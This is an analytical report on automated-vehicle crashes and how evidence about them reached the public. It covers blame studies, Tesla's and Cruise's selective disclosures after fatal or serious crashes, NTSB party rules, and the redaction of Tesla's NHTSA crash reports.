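Research on automated vehicles has mostly used written cases. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) uses cases in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the cases most like Tempe, the machine was driving, the person was supposed to step in, and both failed to act.

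When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed humans more than machines in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied a lot:

| Study | Participants | Material | Extra blame for humans, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online volunteers | Short written cases | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online volunteers | Short written cases | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online volunteers | Cases where the car had to hit either one person or five | 3.6 |
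| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Mock newspaper articles | 2.6 |

Participants blamed the machine less when a person was also present. In the first study, they gave a machine driver 57 points of blame when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, for the same mistake. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient on carmakers. The gap was 2.6 points in the only representative sample, which makes that less alarming, though jurors in a real case would also hear about the driver in far more detail.

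These participants read that both drivers had failed, so the machine's mistake was as easy to notice as the person's, yet they still blamed the person more. The fact that software errors don't show up on video therefore can't be the whole explanation, and publishing the logs might not even out the blame. Low expectations of machines don't seem to explain it either. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but they note that people generally find a voluntary act a more satisfying explanation than a physical cause, and that it isn't clear which of the two a driving computer resembles.

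Blaming the person more can be right, and at Tempe it matched the NTSB's finding of probable cause. But it does harm if people then overlook the company's part.

In other experiments, people blamed the machine more. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues described crashes of partly automated cars and varied whether the automation or the human had caused them. People assigned more blame and judged the crash to be more severe when the automation was the cause, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. Only one party was at fault in Liu's crashes, which partly explains the difference between the two sets of results. But when only one driver erred in the first study by Awad and colleagues, that driver took most of the blame, and it made little difference whether the driver was a person or a machine.

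If the public's view depends on whether one party failed or both did, the order in which evidence comes out matters. In Tempe, the public saw Vasquez's mistake two months before officials confirmed that the car had detected Herzberg.

A robotaxi has no supervising driver to film. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* reports that people put little blame on the users of fully autonomous vehicles and a lot on manufacturers and government. But Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people still held occupants responsible, even though the occupants had no more control over the driving, because people expected them to foresee what might happen.

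### Public attitudes before and after crashes

An online survey of American attitudes to automated vehicles was already running when the Uber car hit Herzberg. Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues collected 1,409 responses from about two weeks before the crash to the end of April 2018 (*Automated Vehicle Failure*, 2022). Trust, acceptance, general impressions and perceived safety all fell after the crash. The first three recovered in about a month, but perceived safety stayed below its earlier level until the survey ended.

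Surveys by AAA, the US motoring organisation, found that the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent in December 2017, then rose to 73 percent in April 2018, after the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona (Fortune, 2018). Well before the crash, in May 2017, 54 percent of adults were at least somewhat worried about driverless vehicles, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. The comments on videos about self-driving cars collected in *YouTube AV 50K* (2018) were most positive in February 2018, became sharply less positive in March and then improved again.

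An earlier death had a smaller effect. In surveys by the consultancy AlixPartners, interest in self-driving cars fell by about three percentage points and awareness of them rose by about ten after news broke in 2016 that a driver had died in a Tesla while using Autopilot (Fortune, 2016).

These figures can't separate the effect of the video from that of the death, because the two came only days apart. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* covers more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes of March 2018, but its analysis also includes a fatal Tesla crash that month. A loss of trust also doesn't mean that people misunderstood what went wrong, since someone who learned that Uber had turned off emergency braking had good reason to trust its cars less.

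The effect of what a company publishes is also hard to separate from other influences. *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts on X by Cruise, a robotaxi company, after a serious accident, and the public's replies to them. The replies were more positive when Cruise's message fitted the stage of the crisis and how far people held the company responsible. However, Cruise chose when and how to post, and it did so while the news was changing. Positive replies are also a poor test of whether readers knew what had happened.

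### Whether added context corrects the errors

Experimenters have tried a few simple corrections. When Caruso and his colleagues told slow-motion viewers how much time had really passed, the bias weakened but did not disappear, Chicago Booth Review reported. *Study: Video Evidence May Be Misleading* (Samarrai, 2016) reports that letting people watch at both speeds also reduced the bias without eliminating it. Turner and colleagues added a name and photograph to remind 425 viewers of the person wearing the body camera. This made almost no difference, though a glimpse of the wearer's moving arms or feet did. All the viewers of the Harris chase read a list of facts that both sides accepted, and they still disagreed. There was no comparison group that didn't see the list, so it is impossible to tell whether it helped.

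These corrections are much simpler than the material investigators release after a crash. None of the experiments gave viewers a sensor log, a timeline of a machine's decisions or an investigator's note. The results for elapsed time suggest that a caption with the correct timing would help somewhat, but that how the video looked would still influence viewers.

More recent work on automated cars has tested explanations as a way to build trust during a drive. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants watched nine simulated drives, each with three explanations of varying accuracy, and rated their comfort and their confidence in the car. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), some participants saw a video about the risks of automated vehicles before simulated drives with or without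 errors. Ratings of comfort and confidence can show whether people would rely on a car, but not whether they understand why one crashed.

The Tempe crash would be a good case for a direct test because investigators have established why the car did not brake. One group could watch only the police clip, another could watch it and read that officers had found the road well lit, and a third could see the software's timeline. Researchers could ask each group why the car hit Herzberg and check the answers against the NTSB's findings.

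## What happens when a company tells its own story first?

The police who posted the Tempe clip had no product to defend. Five days after Elaine Herzberg's death, a Tesla running on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, and Tesla was the first to publish evidence from the logs. At the time, the company was taking part in the official investigation under an agreement that barred it from releasing such information.

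### Why investigators let the maker in

The NTSB has about 400 employees. Each year it investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It cannot keep an expert on every manufacturer's software, so it invites companies to join investigations as "parties". Their engineers help collect the facts and check the factual reports. In return, the companies learn early what went wrong and can start fixing it.

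Parties agree to stay silent about the investigation, with a few exceptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a party may publish facts from the investigation before the NTSB does if the investigator in charge approves. It may also tell its own staff what they need to know to fix a safety problem. The guidance that the NTSB attaches to the party form requires a party to show the investigator a draft before warning customers. Parties may not comment publicly on possible causes until the board adopts its final report.

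The NTSB makes no exception for a party that comments publicly in response to someone else. In 2014 it removed both UPS and the Independent Pilots Association, a pilots' union, from its investigation of a UPS cargo plane crash. The union had issued a press release about the crew's fatigue, and UPS had replied online with its own analysis. "It doesn't matter who started it," said Christopher Hart, then the agency's acting chairman, according to ISHN.

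### Three weeks after the Mountain View crash

At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving to work on US Highway 101 in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. The car moved into the paved wedge between the highway and a left exit lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. An accident 11 days earlier had flattened the crushable shield meant to soften such an impact, and nobody had replaced it. Huang died in hospital.

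On 27 March the NTSB announced that it was sending two investigators and did not yet know whether Autopilot had been on. Tesla published its first post the same day. It had not recovered the car's logs and did not know the cause, but it blamed the damaged barrier for the severity of the crash. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) reports that Tesla promised to share nothing more until the investigation was over, out of respect for the family's privacy.

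Three days later, late on a Friday night, Tesla published a second post. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation* reproduces it in full. Tesla now had the logs and confirmed that Autopilot had been on. It said Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive to put his hands on the wheel, and that the car had not detected them there in the last six seconds before the crash. Tesla also wrote that he had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds and 150 metres but took no action. In much of the rest of the post, Tesla described how safe its cars were.

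An NTSB spokesman told reporters on 1 April that the agency was unhappy. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied on Twitter the next day that Tesla would always immediately release critical crash data affecting public safety. On 6 April Musk and the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, discussed the rules by phone, and Musk said that Tesla wanted to remain a party, according to Sumwalt's later letter to Musk (NTSB 2018).

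On about 10 April, Tesla said in another statement that Huang had used Autopilot at that exact spot even though he had told his family it was unreliable there. The company said "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that he had not been paying attention, despite multiple warnings from the car.

Sumwalt phoned Musk on 11 April to tell him that Tesla was no longer a party, and confirmed this in the letter the next day. He objected that Tesla had issued its statement without consulting the NTSB, and that the statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause. According to Sumwalt, Musk hung up on him. Tesla maintained that it had already withdrawn. By Tesla's own account, the NTSB had warned it the week before that it would lose party status if it made further statements.

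Tesla lost early access to the investigators' findings. The NTSB could still demand Tesla's data, and the company promised to keep helping. *Tesla, Feds clash over release of fatal crash information* (Krisher, 2018) reports that David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, warned that the dispute could delay the investigation. The investigation took 23 months, three more than the one in Tempe, but the NTSB reconstructed the car's last ten seconds in detail, so there is no obvious sign that investigators lacked data.

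### Tesla's case for speaking and the NTSB's case for waiting

Tesla argued that if it stayed silent, a widely reported crash could lead people to think that Autopilot was dangerous, and more of them would die because they stopped using it. Nobody would notice the connection, because a crash that Autopilot prevents leaves no evidence. By Tesla's figures, cars with Autopilot hardware had one death per 320 million miles, compared with one per 86 million for all US vehicles. Tesla had been told to expect an investigation of 12 to 24 months, and it did not want to leave what it considered misleading claims unanswered for that long. Business Insurance reported that the law firm hired by Huang's family was already saying that Autopilot had probably caused his death. Tesla also accused the NTSB of giving the media incomplete information while trying to keep Tesla quiet, though Tesla's statement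 gave no examples.

The NTSB replied that incomplete releases often lead to "speculation and incorrect assumptions about the probable cause", which serves neither the investigation nor the public. It said it would publish only facts it had verified before the final report. Sumwalt also answered the argument about safety, saying in remarks published by The Truth About Cars (2018) that nothing in the agreement stops a company from acting quickly against a threat to the public.

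Tesla's figures do not support its argument. They cover every mile driven by cars with Autopilot hardware, whether or not Autopilot was on, and they compare Teslas with all vehicles on American roads, including much older ones. The log data that Tesla released also did not help any driver avoid a similar crash. Neither post gave drivers the useful warning that Autopilot could follow the wrong lane lines at a left-hand exit and steer towards the barrier.

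Tesla's complaint about delay is stronger. The NTSB published its first detailed facts on 7 June, eleven weeks after the crash, and did not announce a cause until February 2020. The family's lawyers were free to talk throughout. But this is a better reason for investigators to speed up the release of verified facts than for one party to release the facts it chooses.

### What Tesla's statements left out

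The NTSB's preliminary report of June 2018 already filled some of the gaps, and Fortune covered it in *Tesla Model X in California Crash Sped Up Seconds Before Impact* (2018). Wagman's *Tesla crash* (2020) describes the findings the board presented in February 2020. The data on Huang's earlier trips come from Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020).

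| Tesla's statement | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Autopilot completed over 200 trips a day on this stretch | On earlier trips, Autopilot had steered Huang's car towards the same area and he had corrected it |
| Huang received several visual warnings and one audible one earlier in the drive | In the final 19 minutes on Autopilot there were two visual alerts and one audible one, all more than 15 minutes before the crash |
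| The car did not detect his hands in the last six seconds | Correct, but it had detected them for 34 seconds of the last minute |
| He had about five seconds of clear view and took no action | He did not brake or steer. Autopilot had begun steering left 5.9 seconds before impact, and then sped up from 62 to 71 mph |
| The damaged barrier made the crash so severe | Correct |
| The crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention | He was probably distracted by a phone game, but Autopilot's steering was also part of the probable cause |

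Only the last statement was wrong, and only in part. But Tesla had left out nearly everything the car did. The car had left its lane by itself, given no collision warning and not braked automatically. Someone who read the post of 30 March would have pictured a man ignoring recent warnings as his car approached an obstacle in its lane. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, was struck by how silent the car had been, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*. He could point this out only after the preliminary report appeared.

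Tesla may not have finished analysing the logs by 30 March. That would excuse the gaps in its second post, but not its claim eleven days later that there was only one possible explanation.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* names Autopilot's steering, Huang's distraction and his overreliance on the system as the probable cause. It adds that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring made it easier for him to stop paying attention. Investigators could not establish exactly why the car steered left, but suspected a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine and the position of the car ahead. After the crash, Tesla changed its software to recognise faded lines better, warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel, and brake for some objects it could not identify. Huang's family sued, and Tesla settled in 2024.

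### The part of the Cruise crash that reporters did not see

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, also published accurate evidence that left out what its car had done. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

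The first public accounts were unfair to Cruise. The fire department's news release described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle but did not mention the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Reporters blamed the robotaxi, but within minutes of the crash Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong.

Most of what is known about Cruise's next steps comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. By 10:04 p.m., staff had made a slowed-down, 21-second version of the video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended just before the Cruise car reached her. Cruise showed it to news outlets one at a time over a shared screen. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wanted to cut it to four seconds, reportedly to spare viewers the sight of her injuries, but Cruise never used that version.

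At 12:16 a.m. Cruise's communications team drafted a note for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The team did not yet know this was false. At 3:45 a.m. a director posted in the company's emergency chat channel that after the impact the car had moved with her underneath it. The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, reached the channel at 6:28 a.m. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met officials that day. Cruise still kept giving the media the incomplete story and video. Its leaders later told the lawyers they thought they owed less disclosure to the media than to regulators.

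Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and let it "speak for itself", much as Justice Scalia had wanted for the Harris chase. Staff would answer questions about the dragging but not bring it up. The plan was poor because the dragging was visible in only one of the nine camera views and the video had no sound. In three of the meetings, internet problems also probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

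The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. According to the suspension order reproduced by the California DMV (2023), the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the complete video several times, but that the California Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel could not determine from computer records which video Cruise had played, but thought Cruise had probably played the full one or tried to.

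Some evidence suggests that Cruise acted in good faith towards officials. NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting with Cruise. Cruise employees also said they had shown it to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies that day without technical trouble, and had discussed the dragging with them. The lawyers found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on proving that the Nissan had caused the crash. They reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but Cruise and GM were their clients, and they did not interview the regulators.

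In notes on the report, Luu argues that Cruise's conduct was normal for the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large companies. That may be true, but such conduct is still unacceptable from a company whose cars can kill people. If it is normal, AI companies with little experience of safety regulators could repeat Cruise's mistakes.

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy driverless cars, with no set end date. It relied partly on a rule against misrepresenting safety information. The other penalties took longer:

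- **California Public Utilities Commission:** Cruise faced a fine of up to $1.5 million and offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The commission approved a settlement of $112,500 in June 2024.
- **NHTSA:** Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports.
- **Justice Department:** In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid $500,000 under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

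Cruise's admission to the Justice Department is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more generous view of its dealings with regulators. The fines were small for a company backed by GM, but losing its permits ended Cruise's driverless service in California. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits.

### How accurate details can mislead

Tesla published what the driver had failed to do but not what the car had done. Cruise ended its video before its own car hit anyone. In both cases the audience could easily assume that nothing important was missing, and a journalist checking each detail would have found little to correct.

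Neither company necessarily planned this. Both were answering claims they considered unfair, and Cruise was right that the Nissan had hit the woman first. On the night of the crash, one Cruise executive wrote to another that "we are under siege". People in that position look for evidence that clears them, and they may stop looking once they find it. The same pressure exists whenever a company gives the first account of its own failure, as OpenAI did after its July 2026 incident.

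A ban on company statements would prevent companies from releasing evidence selectively, but it would also leave false accusations unanswered. In San Francisco, the public might have kept believing that the robotaxi had caused the whole crash. A better approach would be to let companies speak but give them less control over which evidence is released.

One option is to require companies to release evidence covering the whole period from before the first sign of danger until the vehicle's final stop. In San Francisco, this would have included the dragging. In Mountain View, the last minute of data on steering, speed and the driver's hands would have shown the car turning towards the barrier, but not how long before the crash the warnings came. A company that cites something from earlier in a drive should therefore publish the log back to that point. Any video should also come with a written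 account of what the system did. One sentence about the dragging would have informed reporters without showing them the woman's injuries.

**Having an investigator check the facts** would have caught Tesla's claim that inattention was the only possible explanation. The NTSB's rules already allow a party to publish facts that the investigator in charge has approved. Publishing a short list of verified facts within two weeks would also largely meet Tesla's objection to delay. But the NTSB investigates only selected road crashes, and early official accounts can be wrong too, as the agency's first description of the lighting in Tempe was.

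**A duty to correct** would take the least effort of these measures. Cruise knew within hours that its car had moved again after first stopping. It knew which news outlets it had briefed, so it could have sent them all a correction that morning. NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to update their reports to the agency, but not to correct what they have told the press.

Such a duty would have done little about Tesla's post of 30 March unless it also covered omissions. A company would then have to add anything it learned about its system's behaviour that could change a reader's view of the cause. Somebody would also have to enforce the duty. The DMV had power over Cruise because Cruise could not run driverless cars in California without DMV permits. The NTSB could only take away Tesla's party status, which Tesla was willing to lose.

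## Why are Tesla's crash reports redacted, and what does the public lose?

Tesla could leave the NTSB's investigation of the Mountain View crash, but it must comply with NHTSA's crash-reporting order. A company that fails to report promptly, fully and truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Tesla files thousands of reports, but in nearly all those about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (its more capable Level 2 system, which also works on city streets), it marks the most useful parts as confidential business information, which US law lets an agency withhold from the public.

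### What companies have to report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 because it had few timely sources of information about crashes involving driving automation, and those sources varied by company. The order covers the carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators that NHTSA lists. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

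A company's duty begins when it hears of a crash from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. It must then work out whether the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts as "engaged". The deadline depends on the type of system and the severity of the crash:

| Deadline | Automated driving system (ADS) | Level 2 driver assistance |
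|---|---|---|
| Five days after hearing of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Damage above $1,000, or less if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone | No report |

If a Tesla on Autopilot wrecks a parked car, the crash does not appear in the data if no air bag opens and nobody goes to hospital, but a robotaxi that scrapes the same car must be reported. Adding the two sets of reports together or comparing their totals therefore makes little sense.

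The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report a fatal crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). NHTSA also stopped requiring Level 2 reports when the only trigger was that a vehicle was towed, so the totals from before and after June 2025 are not strictly comparable.

The crash reports NHTSA posts each month show the company, model, city, month, road type, what the vehicle hit, its speed before the crash, and how badly anyone was hurt. NHTSA removes the exact date, the exact location, and part of the vehicle's identification number.

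A company may claim three answers in a crash report as confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions, such as roads and weather, that the system is meant for), and the crash narrative. It can hide either of the first two by ticking a box, but in the narrative it must bracket the specific words it considers confidential. It must also send NHTSA's lawyers a letter supporting the claim. NHTSA's instructions call for "narrowly tailored" requests, but Tesla has hidden whole narratives. Without these three answers, a reader learns that a crash happened, but not what the car did, which software was driving, or whether that software was meant for those conditions.

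The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office to collect the information, and in 2026 it applied to extend that approval. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, NHTSA plans to keep the redactions and expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. The agency has continued to publish reports, including some on crashes in September 2026.

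In May 2026, Consumer Reports supported the extension but objected to the redactions. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argued that researchers and the public need the narratives to understand how crashes happen. It also cited the group's own survey, in which 89 percent of Americans said that self-driving car companies should have to report collisions to regulators. The survey question did not cover who should be able to read the reports.

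### Which companies hide the narrative

For most of a year, Tesla was the only company that redacted every narrative in the ADS data, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, and smaller operators such as Zoox, Avride and May Mobility gave detailed accounts, often several paragraphs long.

The Level 2 data has a much bigger gap. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation last updated in October 2026, found that Tesla had filed about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. It also found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla's choice to redact alone removes about 85 percent of the narratives from the public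 Level 2 data.

The number of reports is still rising. July 2026 set a record, with 236 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The record does not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than other makers', because Tesla learns of more crashes through its telemetry, and Electrek believes that Tesla owners also drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else.

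NHTSA has also questioned whether Tesla reports crashes on time. In August 2025 it opened an audit after finding that Tesla had filed many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA was still investigating Tesla's reporting in October 2026, according to Electrek.

One late report concerned a fatal crash on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, according to NHTSA's (2026) summary of its investigation into whether Full Self-Driving can detect when its cameras cannot see well. The deadline runs from the day a company hears of a crash, so the delay alone doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rule. The day after filing, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla's later analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the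 nine crashes that NHTSA had identified.

### What 17 robotaxi narratives showed about fault

In May 2026 Tesla refiled its robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claims. The 17 crashes had happened in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a Tesla safety monitor in the car. Electrek summarised every narrative, and the crashes sort roughly as follows:

| What happened | Crashes |
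|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla, usually while it was stopped | 8 |
| Tesla's software drove or reversed into a stationary object or parked vehicle | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into a stationary object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |
| A tyre punctured on uneven pavement and then hit a curb | 1 |

Most of the crashes in the top row were minor. A truck ran into the back of a Tesla at a stop sign, a pedicab clipped a mirror at a red light, and a city bus sideswiped a waiting car as it turned. The software's mistakes included hitting a metal chain across a car park entrance, hitting a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, and reversing into a wooden electricity pole. Thirteen of the 17 crashes caused only property damage, and just one sent anyone for medical care.

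Electrek correctly concluded that most of the crashes were not the fault of the automated system, but this conclusion leaves out Tesla's remote operators. Tesla's software or staff caused at least seven of the 17 crashes, nearly as many as other road users did.

The redactions hid the role of remote operators in crashes, which few people outside Tesla would have thought to ask about. In July 2025, a car stopped at the side of a street and would not move on, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control and drove it over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. No passengers were on board either time, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The redacted report described the fence crash only as a collision between an automated car and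 a fixed object that caused a minor injury, so readers would probably have blamed the software. A later batch of reports included another remote-operator crash, in Houston, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla wrote these accounts, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them against the video. Still, the large share of rear-end collisions is plausible, since Electrek notes that Waymo's reports follow the same pattern. Tesla also included the embarrassing cases.

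The release probably helped Tesla. Electrek, a frequent critic, called the earlier secrecy a "self-inflicted wound" and later gave Tesla credit for ending it, because the narratives made its safety record look better. Tesla has continued to publish them. In September 2026 it reported a crash in Dallas that appears in the data as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalisation. According to the narrative, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a customer later claimed to have sought medical care.

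The Level 2 narratives stayed hidden, including those on fatal crashes.

### When company information counts as confidential

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from someone else. For decades, when companies had been required to submit the information, courts mostly asked whether releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information is now confidential if the company customarily keeps it private, at least when the agency has given some assurance that it will keep it private too.

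NHTSA wrote the crash-reporting order with that decision in mind, and the order cites it. NHTSA expressly refuses to promise confidentiality for most of the form, so that companies cannot later argue they relied on such a promise. NHTSA does not do so for the three fields that have a confidentiality box.

Since 2016, Congress has allowed an agency to withhold exempt information only if the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. For Exemption 4, several judges have taken this to mean genuine harm to a company's business, which would discourage others from giving the government similar information. These judges are therefore considering part of the old question about competitive harm again.

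The worry that publication will discourage others from sharing information makes most sense when companies share it voluntarily. Carmakers must file crash reports or face fines, so publication can't discourage them from reporting altogether. It could lead them to write vaguer narratives, but Waymo and the other robotaxi operators still write detailed ones, knowing that anyone can read them.

### The Washington Post's lawsuit

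The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 to get more of the crash data, and Tesla asked the court to keep it private. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to judge how well each version of its technology works and perhaps to count the crashes linked to each system. As The Drive summarised the argument, the data would let rivals "read ahead" in their own development by showing them what they would normally have to pay a great deal to learn.

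Tesla's argument is reasonable for software versions, because a rival that saw crashes fall after a particular update would know to study that update. But a safety researcher or car buyer would want the same information for a different reason. The argument is weaker for narratives. A rival learns almost nothing from reading that a truck hit a stationary Tesla, and where the software was at fault, the narrative might help other carmakers avoid the same mistakes.

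Tesla also fears that people may misread published evidence and wrongly conclude that its systems are dangerous, a concern it raised after the Mountain View crash. People do misread crash data, but the robotaxi reports suggest that redaction makes this more likely, because readers who can see only the number of crashes will tend to blame the car for all of them.

On 25 March 2026 a federal judge in Washington, DC, gave each side part of what it wanted. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the ruling:

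| Information | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tesla's crash narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's system versions | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Whether Teslas were within their operating conditions | NHTSA had not shown that release would cause foreseeable harm |
| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA had not justified its redactions |
| Exact crash locations | Undecided until the judge knows more about the privacy interests |

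Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the protected version information covers hardware as well as software, and that the judge accepted that releasing it and the crash narratives would harm Tesla competitively.

Part of the judge's reasoning makes it hard for anyone to challenge a secretive company. In deciding whether information is confidential, the judge considered how Tesla usually treats it, not how the industry does, so Waymo's openness did not help the Post's case. The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's practice of "routinely" granting Tesla's confidentiality requests, because Tesla had come to rely on it, so each request that NHTSA grants without much scrutiny makes the next one harder to refuse.

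The Post also pointed out that Tesla owners can already see data about their own cars in an app or on the touchscreen. The judge was not persuaded, because seeing individual data points is different from having the whole collection that Tesla gave NHTSA.

Other manufacturers did less well because NHTSA had relied on their requests for confidentiality and its own past decisions to grant them. The judge wanted evidence of how each company actually treats the information, which Tesla had supplied itself.

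The ruling permits NHTSA to withhold Tesla's narratives but doesn't prevent Tesla from publishing them, and the robotaxi release came about two months later. It is hard to see why accounts of robotaxi crashes are safe to publish when accounts of Autopilot crashes are not. Tesla could reply that 17 accounts reveal little, while nearly 4,000 would show rivals where its software fails most often. The larger set would also show this to the public, which is the best reason to publish it.

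Tesla also claims confidentiality for material outside the report form. On 3 March 2026 NHTSA asked for data on eight crashes that Tesla had reported. Six days later, in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answer confidential under Exemption 4.

### Matching redacted reports to known deaths

A redacted report still contains enough detail to identify some crashes. Electrek searches local news for a fatal crash that matches the report's city, month, vehicle model and time. It converts the time from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to local time, compares it with the time the police gave, and checks that no other crash that month matches.

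For example, Tesla reported that a 2024 Model X with driver assistance engaged had been in a fatal collision with a motorcycle in Moraine, Ohio, at 00:09 UTC (8:09 p.m. local time). Police had said a motorcyclist died in Moraine at about 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found that it was the only fatal motorcycle crash there that month. News reports had described the other vehicle as a sedan without identifying it as a Tesla.

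Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes by 15 October 2026. The public had heard these described as ordinary accidents, with no mention of driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three in November.

In two of the matches, another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped on a highway, a possible pattern that would be hard to notice from either crash alone. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Model 3 from behind while it was stopped in a live interstate lane, killing the Tesla's driver. Troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. A few weeks later in Mesa, Arizona, another vehicle ran into a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a highway at 3 a.m., and the Tesla's driver also died. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged in both crashes. The software may have stopped the cars for no good reason, or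 because the drivers were asleep or ill and not responding. These explanations call for different remedies, and a full narrative could help investigators and the public tell them apart.

Even with matching, outsiders can't confirm whether a car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, because Tesla hides the version. Electrek acknowledges this in its account of a crash in Clute, Texas. In other cases, it suspects Full Self-Driving, but only infers this from the car turning at a junction or having reached a stop sign.

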